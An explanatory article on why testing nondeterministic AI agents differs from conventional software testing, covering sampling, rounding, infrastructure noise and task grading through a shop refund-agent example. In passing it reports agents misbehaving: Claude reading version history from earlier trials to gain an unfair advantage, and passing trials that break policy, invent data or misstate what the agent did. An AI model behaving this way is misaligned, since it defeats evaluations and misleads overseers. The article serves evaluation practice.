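# Evaluating Nondeterministic AI Agents: How Behavioural Testing and Continuous Evaluation Differ from Conventional Software Testing

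## Why an agent breaks the assumptions of ordinary software tests

An AI agent is software in which a language model, a program that generates text, chooses and takes actions over several steps to complete a task. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order, check the refund policy and refund the customer. Anyone who deploys an agent to customers needs to find out how well it works, both before release and for as long as it is in use. Much of what software engineers know about testing ordinary programs also applies to agents, but their established methods rely on some assumptions about how programs behave that don't fit agents well.

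### Tests and pipelines in ordinary software

The smallest common test is the unit test, which runs one small piece of a program, often a single function, and compares the result with a value the developer wrote down in advance. Suppose the shop has a function that calculates the refund on a returned item. The test gives it a price of £40 and a restocking fee of 10%, and fails unless the answer is exactly £36. If the function normally uses a database or a payment service, the developer replaces it with a test double, a stand-in that always returns the same prepared answer, so that nothing outside the function can affect the result. An end-to-end test checks the whole system. For example, a script places an order on a copy of the website, sends the item back and checks that the refund reaches the customer's account. This kind of test is slower, and the cause of a failure is harder to find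 because more parts of the system could be at fault.

Teams run these tests through a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) describes integration as automatically building and testing code, and delivery as extending that automation to production. When a developer submits a change, a server builds the program and runs the tests, and the results determine whether the change goes any further. A rule that blocks or allows a release according to test results is a release gate, and it can be strict. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), a study of a large commercial database system, describes a process in which a change enters the main code automatically only if every test passes. At Google, tests ran once before a change entered the shared code and again before release, and all of a project's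 tests had to pass both times (Micco, *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, 2016). The main purpose of the gate is to catch regressions, which are real falls in performance from one version to the next.

### One refund request, step by step

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and the loop in which it acts. A tool is a function that the scaffold runs when the model's output names it.

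Say a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The scaffold sends the model this message, a prompt containing the shop's standing instructions, and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a short piece of structured text that names the order-lookup tool and gives an order number. The scaffold parses the text, runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation (one kettle, £40, delivered six days ago) and calls the model again. The model might next name the tool that fetches the refund policy, and then the tool that issues the £40 refund. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the customer with no tool call in it. The code for this is short. An example in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) runs a single turn of the loop in about a dozen lines of Python.

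Those lines don't fix the order of events. On another run, the model may request a photograph first, or issue the refund without fetching the policy.

Most of the terms used to describe agent evaluation here appear in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A task is one test case, consisting of a starting situation (a database that contains the kettle order), an instruction (the customer's message) and a criterion of success. A trial, or run, is one attempt by the agent at one task. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, regardless of what the agent says about it. If the agent writes "your refund is on its way" but the database holds no refund, the outcome is that there is no refund. The trajectory is the sequence of actions and tool results, so two trials can reach the same outcome by different trajectories.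 The log is the full record of the trial, including the inputs, the trajectory, any reasoning the model wrote out, the outcome and the grading. A grader, which may be code, a language model or a person, decides whether the trial succeeded. Behavioural testing means running tasks against the whole agent in this way to examine what it does in a given situation, without reference to how its makers built it.

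Suppose a shop tests its refund agent on 50 tasks. The agent always succeeds on the 25 simple ones, but it succeeds only half the time on each of the other 25, which have complications such as two similar orders or part payment by voucher. A single run through all 50 tasks therefore produces an average of 37.5 successes. If the shop requires the agent to pass every task in a run, and the trials are independent, the agent will pass with probability (1/2)<sup>25</sup>, or about once in 34 million runs.

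### Five working assumptions

Conventional testing takes the following for granted, at least as a working approximation:

1. The same input gives the same result.
2. Someone can write down the right result beforehand.
3. Behaviour changes only when the code changes.
4. A failed test points to a defect.
5. A test run costs almost nothing.

Ziftci and Cavalcanti, two engineers at Google, state the assumption that a regression test always passes or always fails when nothing is modified and the configuration stays the same. Half of the refund agent's tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because the model generates text partly by chance and because tools and surroundings vary. Ordinary programs also contain unpredictable parts, such as database reads, parallel threads and random identifiers. AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* points out that these usually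 sit at the edge of the application, where a test double can replace them without loss. In an agent, the unpredictable part is the model at its centre. If a developer replaces the model with a test double, the test gives the same result every time, but it tests only the scaffold. In *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), Andrew Donheiser of the software company Red Hat imagines an update after which an agent runs a web search every time a user types "Hello". All the unit tests pass, because each one gives the scaffold a prepared model response and none tests the model's decision to search.

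The correct result is easy to specify for the £36 refund, but the agent's reply to an annoyed customer has countless acceptable wordings, and the steps can come in several acceptable orders. Testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is a way to determine the correct result, and sometimes nobody has one. Part of a refund task avoids the problem, because the database shows whether the right amount went back to the right customer. Even a criterion that looks clear can produce the wrong verdict, though. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking task in a public set of simulated customer-service problems, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader recorded a failure. An airline might well agree with the grader. In production, a team may not learn the correct result until months later. *Measuring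 Agents in Production* (2025), which combines 20 case studies with a survey of practitioners, found that coding agents are unusual in having a quick check, since a team can compile the code and run its tests. A team with an insurance agent learned about errors from financial losses and delayed approvals for patients.

A CI/CD pipeline runs when the code changes because that is when the software's behaviour could have broken. The shop's agent, however, calls a model that another company hosts and updates. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fictional smart-home agent that turns on the lights when a user says it's too dark to read. Some weeks later, after an unannounced model update, it sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on instead. No developer has changed the code, so no pipeline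 has run. Announced updates can also cause problems, and some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* keep an old model running beside its successor because the newer one breaks workflows built around the old one's behaviour. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes evidence as expiring when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change. A test result for an agent therefore needs a date and a full description of the configuration, and it can also go stale through slow drift without any deliberate change.

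Suppose the shop runs its 50 tasks on Monday and again on Tuesday without changing anything. Each of the 25 unreliable tasks has a one-in-four chance of passing on Monday and failing on Tuesday, so about six tasks will seem to have broken overnight. A developer who looks for the change that broke them will find none. An agent that mishandles half of its voucher refunds does have a defect, but the defect was there on Monday too, hidden by a lucky pass. At other times the fault lies in the task. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task. It cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, which found that some instructions asked for a script without saying where to save it, even though the grader looked for it in one particular place.

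Testing an agent is slower and more expensive than running a unit test, which finishes in milliseconds. Each trial of the refund agent takes several calls to a commercial model, and using a second language model as grader adds to the bill. Hasan and colleagues cite a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations when the grader is a top reasoning model. If the shop gives each task eight trials, the default in Red Hat's guide, one evaluation comes to 400 conversations and about $32 for grading alone. That is affordable once a night, but a team that submits a hundred code changes a day would spend more than $3,000 daily if it tested each one, on top of the cost of running the agent, and the wait would be a bigger problem than the money. Such prices go out of date quickly, but teams have usually responded by running these tests less often. Donheiser recommends unit tests on every proposed change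 and behavioural tests nightly. *AgentLens* (2026), an account of how one team evaluates its coding agents, describes a pipeline that runs nightly or weekly, or when a researcher starts it by hand. The drawback is that a bad result in the morning may come from any of the previous day's changes.

### What conventional testing already knows

Testers have long known that the five assumptions are idealisations even for ordinary software. A flaky test is one that both passes and fails on the same version of the code. Micco reported that at Google about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. When a test went from passing to failing, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. That figure is ten years old and comes from one company with an unusual volume of tests. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites research on Travis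 CI, a hosted pipeline service, in which only 13% of failed test-suite runs were flaky. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the first counts changes in single tests and the second counts failures of whole suites, but the Google figure can't be taken as typical of software in general. Flakiness is still widespread. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 649 projects that make up the OpenStack cloud software and found that 55% were affected by flaky tests with effects in more than one project.

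Rerunning tests also takes computing time. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAP uses 500 hours of computing time a day to rerun flaky failures for the main branch of one product. It also describes an earlier project that ran test suites 10,000 times and still did not find every flaky test.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the nondeterminism of agents with flakiness. The comparison describes the symptom fairly, but the usual remedies for flakiness don't suit agents. Engineers treat a flaky result as noise, typically from the test or its surroundings, and they fix the test, retry it or take it out of the gate until someone has time to repair it. Even in ordinary software, Micco warns, a test set aside in this way may conceal a real bug. The refund agent's variation is in the product itself, and customers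 will encounter it. Setting aside the 25 unreliable tasks would make the pipeline pass by removing every task that reveals a problem.

The oracle problem also has established answers. In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that must hold for any input, for instance that a refund never exceeds the price paid. In metamorphic testing, the developer compares two runs whose results should be related in a known way. For example, the same complaint in different words should lead to the same refund. Both methods work much better for outcomes in a database than for free text. Because the agent varies between runs, a single violation of a metamorphic relation is weaker evidence of a fault than it would be for an ordinary function.

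A large part of an agent is ordinary code. A check that stops any refund above £100 without a manager's approval is a conditional statement, and a unit test can determine whether it works. Unit tests can also check the schema that defines which arguments a tool accepts and the function that writes the refund to the database. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. It says that unit tests work for deterministic components, such as tools and memory, but that the model's output varies, so testing it requires records of what the model did.

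Xiong and colleagues found that, in ten large open-source agent systems, an average of 22% of the lines of code depend on the model's output. Conventional tests can cover these lines too, because a developer can feed the scaffold a malformed tool call and check that it responds properly. A team that neglects unit tests because agents are unpredictable therefore gives up protection that would take little effort to get. The systems' existing tests reached only 44% of the model-dependent lines on average, ranging from 5% in one project to 93% in another. When the researchers planted artificial faults in that code, the tests caught about a third. A test generator they built for the purpose found 122 bugs in the systems, of which developers had confirmed 69 by the time of writing.

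### How agent projects test in practice

Hasan and colleagues give the most detailed account of the tests developers write for agents. They extracted every test function from the Python test files of 39 open-source agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and 439 applications built with them. This yielded about 16,000 test functions from the frameworks and 111,000 from the applications. They then randomly sampled 377 framework tests and 382 application tests, in proportion to each project's size, and classified by hand what each test examined and how.

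Around 1% of the tests covered prompts. About 5% covered the model itself in both frameworks and applications, compared with the 24 to 30% that earlier research had found in conventional machine-learning projects. Tools and similar resources were tested more often, in 30% of framework tests and 39% of application tests. Few tests used methods designed for variable output. DeepEval, a library in which a language model grades the answer, was used in 1.1% of application tests and in no framework tests.

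Hasan and colleagues call the neglect of prompts a critical blind spot, and they attribute the general pattern to developers' preference for components they can control and observe. The figure for prompts is rough, since 1% of such a sample is about four tests, but no plausible sampling error would make the true share large. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only unit tests in conventionally named Python files, from projects that the researchers began collecting in June 2025. A prompt has no behaviour apart from the model that processes it, so a unit test is an awkward way to examine one. A team that evaluates its prompts with separate scripts or on an outside platform would appear in these data never to test them.

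A later survey partly supports that reservation. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and counted how many had each kind of test. Of these, 87% had conventional tests and 50% had some evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test of the agent's behaviour. Eight projects (5%) tested for attacks such as prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or file steers the agent away from its user's instructions. A single script was enough for a project to count, so 50% is a generous measure of how thoroughly projects evaluate behaviour.

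Companies with agents already in use seem to rely on people instead. In the case studies of *Measuring Agents in Production*, 15 of the 20 teams had no curated set of tasks with expected results and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Among the 31 survey responses about evaluation methods, 74% reported human checking, 52% a language model as grader and 42% fixed rules. A specialist who approves or rejects each answer can stop a wrong refund, but each verdict covers only one trial and does not show how often the shop's agent would handle the same request correctly.

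## Where the variation between runs comes from

An agent's model picks its words partly at random, and the servers that run it add small numerical differences. The tools, the simulated customer and the grader can also behave differently from one trial to the next. Real customers will encounter only some of this variation, because the rest comes from the test itself.

### Sampling and temperature

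A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub> / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub> / *T*)

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the probabilities spread. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

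Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the formula for a customer-support agent. To keep it simple, they treat each possible action as a single token. Looking up the order has a score of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The probabilities depend on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny |
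|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, two runs that reach this point will take the same action about 47% of the time, compared with about 76% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, so "temperature 0" in practice means that the software always picks that token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

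A different token often changes only the wording of a chatbot's answer, but it can change an agent's tool call, and the result of that call becomes part of the next prompt. If the shop's agent escalates the kettle complaint straight away, it never sees the order record, so everything it writes afterwards is based on different information.

### Rounding and shared servers

Greedy decoding often produces different text from one run to the next, even though it involves no random draw. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision and round the results of their sums, so the order in which they add several numbers can change the total.

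Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078, between 1 and 2. Suppose the agent's score for looking up the order is the sum of 1 and four contributions of 0.003 each, and its score for escalating the case is 1.0078.

- If the processor adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.012. Adding 1 gives 1.012, which rounds to 1.0156, and the agent looks up the order.
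- If the processor starts from 1, the first addition gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1. The same happens with the other three contributions. The total is 1, and the agent escalates the case.

A real model adds up far more terms, and rounding can change its choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

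Near-ties between tokens are common enough to affect whole answers. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model over 32,640 token choices, once with each text alone and once with 32 texts processed together. The preferred token changed in 62 cases, all among the 1,405 where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. At that rate of 0.19%, a 500-token answer would contain at least one change about 60% of the time if the choices were independent.

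Running the same texts alone a second time gave identical results. Rounding is therefore not random in itself, and something must alter the order of addition for results to vary. On a hosted model, that is usually other people's requests, because a server processes many requests together, in a batch, to keep its graphics processors (GPUs) fully used. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, part of the GPU would be idle, so the software splits the sum in two and computes (a+b)+(c+d). When the batch holds four requests, the GPU has enough work without splitting, so the software computes each sum in order, as ((a+b)+c)+d. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argue in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog that this varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent results.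 The shop's agent may therefore answer the same complaint differently when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

Hardware also affects the results. Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve. AIME has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The text varied far more than the scores, with more than 90% of the answers on the larger set diverging somewhere.

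A quick check can easily miss this variation if it uses only one text length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that texts of 512 tokens gave identical scores at every batch size they tried, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps.

Numerical differences also affect runs at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities in four models and found that those between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. Such a shift can change which token is selected when a random draw falls close to the boundary between two tokens.

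### Tools, simulated customers and graders

A tool can return different results for exactly the same call. Stock levels and web pages change, and a payment service may respond in one trial but time out in the next, which makes the scaffold retry. Results may depend on the date too. If the shop accepts returns within 30 days, a test order with a fixed delivery date will qualify this week but not next month. Trials can also interfere with each other. Once one trial has refunded the £40 for the kettle, the next trial on the same database will find the order already refunded.

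In tests of conversations, a second language model often plays the customer, working from a short brief. Its wording varies for the same reasons as the agent's. In one trial it may give the order number in its first message, and in the next it may mention only "the kettle", although the account has two kettles on it. Real customers differ in the same way, so this variation is partly useful. However, the simulated customer may also depart from its brief, for instance by accepting a voucher that it should have refused, and the resulting failure is not evidence of a fault in the agent.

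An LLM judge, a language model that grades the agent's work, may give different verdicts on the same outcome, whereas code that compares the database with the expected refund will always give the same one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty list judges and regression suites among the systems that rely on the false assumption that greedy decoding is repeatable. A team can measure the judge's variation separately, without rerunning the agent, by having the judge grade the same stored logs several times, but this doesn't show whether its verdicts are correct.

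### How far scores move, and how early runs part

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect of these sources on coding agents. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from public software projects in which the agent has to resolve a reported issue and automated tests check the result. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds and ran every pair at the model's recommended temperature and at 0, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories.

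Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The model Qwen3-32B, for example, solved anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% of the tasks with the R2E-Gym scaffold. A developer who ran it once before a change and once after could have seen a five-point improvement from a change that did nothing. The following table gives the mean score and standard deviation for each configuration:

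| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

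Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs. The spread was larger at temperature 0 in some rows, but ten runs are too few to establish that temperature 0 increased it. Greedy decoding did not make the agents repeatable, because if it had, every figure after the ± in the last column would be zero.

The study covers one kind of task, and none of its agents solved more than about two thirds of the problems. The results of an agent that solves nearly all of them can vary less. Both scaffolds also kept the whole conversation in the prompt. Many agents in use summarise it when it grows long, which adds another step that can differ between runs.

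Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories on the same task to find the first token that differed. It typically appeared within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of this token, counted from the end of the shared prompt, was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0.

One of their examples comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object, which divides a long list into pages. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model guessed which file to search and found the right one, but inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke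 the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task. No tool had run before token 94, so the split must have come from the model's computation rather than its environment.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that outputs diverged later in a different setting. They ran 350 chat requests through a Llama model one at a time and then again on a busy server, and the two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens before they differed. The type of model may partly explain why they diverged later. Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview write out long reasoning before they act, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens are often almost tied in such models.

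Any change of wording counts as a divergence, and most are harmless. Two runs can diverge at token 5 and both solve the task, so an early divergence does not mean that the outcome was decided early. The Django case shows how a small difference can grow into a failure, but the study does not measure how often that happens or at which step a failing run could still have recovered.

### Memory limits and other infrastructure

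The computer an agent works on can also shift the agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line problems, on its own machines, its scores did not match the public leaderboard. Infrastructure errors ended as many as 6% of tasks. Each trial ran in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's provider tolerated short spikes.

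Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Up to the threefold setting, the agent's score barely changed, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. From there to no limit, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory must have been helping the agent solve problems. The score differed by 6 points between the strict limit and no limit.

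One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some language models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, memory runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. The memory limit can therefore affect which of two models looks better.

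The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this. They advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups match. Running more trials will not correct for a difference in setups, because a memory limit that is too tight biases every trial in the same direction, and averaging removes only random variation.

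### Removing the variation or measuring it

Conventional testers would remove all of this variation, and they would be right to remove the part that customers never encounter, such as a refund left over from the previous trial. Before each trial, the shop should restore the database from a saved copy, clear the agent's memory and set the clock to a fixed date. This takes some computing time and engineering work. It also makes the test tidier than production, where records are sometimes incomplete and services time out, so the shop needs separate tasks that introduce those problems. For the container's memory, Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system kills the container, close enough together that the score is the same at both.

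Removing the model's own variation is harder to justify. Setting the temperature to 0 leaves the rounding differences in place and can change the agent's ability. A team that tests at 0 and deploys at 1 is therefore testing a different agent from the one its customers will use. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with nano-agent and by 15 points with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 was unaffected, so a team can't know the effect on its own agent without measuring it.

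Some hosted models no longer let testers choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores the temperature setting, so an old test that sets it to 0 will run at some other value without raising an error. GPT-5 mini rejects any temperature except 1, according to an error message posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Rejection is better for testers because they learn that their setting was not applied.

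A fixed seed keeps the sampling but makes it repeatable, because the algorithm that generates the random draws produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed, prompt and settings will write identical text if the underlying computation is also identical. On a shared server, it usually isn't. In another forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI has marked the setting as obsolete in one of its interfaces and left it out of another. Even a seed that works fixes only one of the many paths the agent might take. If the shop edits one sentence of its instructions, the probabilities shift and the same draws select different tokens, so one seeded run before the edit and one after it are still only two samples.

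Batch-invariant inference addresses the rounding differences by making the GPU add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests share the batch. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, both support it, but it is slow. Zhao and colleagues measured 88.4 milliseconds per generation step for a batch of 32 requests, compared with 19.4 normally, and found that throughput fell by up to 74%. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of eleven required repeatable output, the whole server slowed from 931 tokens per second to 415.

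Both groups were presenting faster alternatives, so they had reason to highlight the worst cases. Zhao and colleagues pad each batch to a constant size during generation, which brought the step down to 32.6 milliseconds. Gond and colleagues generate text in the usual way, recompute it in blocks under fixed conditions and go back wherever the two versions disagree. More than half of requests never needed this correction. Another option is to run the model with 32-bit numbers. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, this reduced the share of diverging answers from more than 90% to 2.2% but doubled memory use and running time.

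All of these methods require control of the server, which a shop that rents its model from another company doesn't have. The guarantee is also narrow, because Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, number format, number of GPUs and low-level software version. An agent can also produce repeatable text without behaving reliably. If the refund agent handles half of all voucher cases correctly, a fully deterministic setup will show the same success or the same failure each time a case is repeated, so the repeated runs won't reveal the 50% success rate.

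Recorded tool responses serve as a test double for the agent's environment. The team saves every tool call and its result from one trial, and in later trials the scaffold returns the saved results instead of contacting the real services. This is fast and inexpensive, and no real payments are made. However, the agent may make a call that isn't in the recording, such as searching by the customer's email address when the recorded lookup used an order number. The team can count that trial as a failure, which penalises a good approach, or pass the call to the live service, which brings the variation back. Replay can therefore test only the recorded path, and many trials will leave that path because trajectories diverge early. A working copy of the order system, with its own database, can answer any reasonable call, but it takes much longer to build and has to be kept consistent with the original.

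Repeatable runs are most useful for diagnosis. If an agent refunded the wrong order, a developer can feed it the same prompt and tool results, change one component at a time and see which change prevents the mistake. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic and seeded runs for this purpose. To find out how the agent will behave in production, they recommend leaving the variation in and measuring success rates and types of failure over many runs.

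## Writing the tasks and choosing how to grade them

A success rate depends on the tasks and the grader as much as on the agent. If a task is ambiguous or the grader rejects correct work, more runs will only make a wrong estimate more precise.

### Building the suite

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Early in development, a change to the agent usually has a large effect, so a small suite can detect it. Tasks can come from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that developers already run by hand. Turning failures into tasks carries over from ordinary testing, where many teams write a regression test for each bug they fix.

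Complaints leave out the everyday requests that go well, and an agent that hasn't launched yet has no complaints. *AgentLens* therefore asked programmers to describe the work they had done that day or the day before, and gave more weight to recent activities. It also sorted anonymised summaries of real chats into clusters and added tasks for large clusters that its suite didn't cover.

The next step is to define success. Anthropic's standard is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict. The shop can test this by giving two experienced support workers the same draft task and a few finished conversations to grade separately. If one accepts a refund to the customer's card and the other says part of it should go back to a gift voucher, the policy needs a clearer rule before anyone tests an agent against it.

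Anthropic also advises that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks, but this can be taken too far. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line problems, revised 28 of its 89 tasks, including 16 in which the instruction and the test did not match. An earlier audit by the AI company Z.ai had repaired such tasks by adding the test's requirements to the instruction. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), the maintainers more often loosened the test to accept any correct solution, to avoid giving the agent part of the answer. The better repair depends on whether a user would need the detail being tested. For example, the instruction should name a folder if a user would need the file there, but the test should accept any folder if the requirement is only an accident of how someone wrote the test.

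Each task also needs a reference solution, a known series of actions that passes every grader. It proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct trial. It is also useful to check that an agent that does nothing fails.

An agent that refunds everyone will do well on a suite that contains only valid refund requests. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its chat product, and needed both questions that called for a search and questions the model should answer from memory. Red Hat's example suite includes the message "Hello" and a demand to see all customer records, both with an empty list of expected tools. The shop could add a return requested after 45 days and a refund request for somebody else's order. However, if 10 of the 50 tasks call for no refund, an agent that never acts will leave the database correct in all ten and score 20%. Those tasks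 therefore need a second check, such as whether the agent gave the customer the right reason for refusing.

Restoring a clean environment before each trial also removes leftovers that would help the agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials.

### One refund task in full

The following task is one of the 25 that the shop's agent passes only half the time.

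| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The date is 10 June. Order 1047 is a £40 kettle, delivered on 4 June, for which the customer paid £30 by card and £10 by gift voucher. The same account holds order 1052, a second kettle at £35. |
| Policy | The shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days of delivery, to the original payment methods. The agent must check the customer's postcode before it changes an order. |
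| Simulated customer's brief | The kettle from order 1047 arrived cracked, and you want £40 back on your card. Give the order number and postcode only when asked. If the agent explains that £10 must go back to the voucher, accept this. |
| Final state | Order 1047 has refunds of £30 to the card and £10 to the voucher. No other order has changed. |
| Hard rules | The agent issues no refund before a successful postcode check. Refunds never exceed the price paid. The agent opens no other customer's account. |
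| Question for an LLM judge | Did the agent tell the customer the correct amounts and where each would go? Answer yes, no or unknown. |
| Reference solution | Check the postcode, look up the order, fetch the policy, issue both refunds and tell the customer. |

The comparison of final states ignores timestamps and contact notes, which can differ between correct trials. A companion task moves the delivery date back to April, so the correct outcome is no refund.

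Each part of the grading covers something that the others miss:

| Grader | What it can catch here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the final state | £40 refunded to the card, or a refund for the wrong kettle | It misses a skipped identity check and can reject a valid result that nobody foresaw |
| Assertion on tool calls | The agent never fetched the policy | It can fail an agent that took another valid route |
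| Rule that must never be broken | A refund before the postcode check | It covers only the rules that somebody wrote down |
| LLM judge | A message that promises £40 to the card | Its verdicts vary and are sometimes wrong |
| Person | A correct reply that would still annoy a customer | People are slow and expensive, and they disagree |

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, with a language model where the task needs more flexibility, and with people mainly to check the other graders. It also suggests partial credit, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The shop can record partial credit as a separate figure, because if it averaged everything into one score, a high mark for tone could offset a wrong payment.

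### Grading the result or the path

Anthropic considers it too rigid to check that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order, which is many developers' first instinct, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't anticipate. Ordinary tests that specify exactly how a function must call its test doubles have a similar weakness, because they break whenever a developer reorganises the code.

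*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from *τ-Bench*, a widely used set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and an online shop. In one task, a customer wants to change the flight, the passenger and the baggage on a booking. The answer key listed the three updates in one order, although the airline's policy allowed others. In another task, the key required a booking with no checked bags, although three free bags would have been equally valid. A check on the final state can therefore also be too strict, and the remedy is to list every acceptable state.

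The opposite concern is that a correct result can conceal misconduct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench, with four trials of each task, and had GPT-5 examine the full record of each trial. It looked for six faults:

- an action that broke the policy
- a false statement about the policy
- a claim about an action that didn't match what the agent had done
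- invented data
- disregard for the customer's stated wishes
- an unanswered question

Between 27% and 78% of the trials that τ-bench had passed contained at least one of these, depending on the model and domain. When such trials counted as failures, success rates on the shop tasks fell from 79% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and from 68% to 16% for Mistral-Large-3, which dropped below Kimi.

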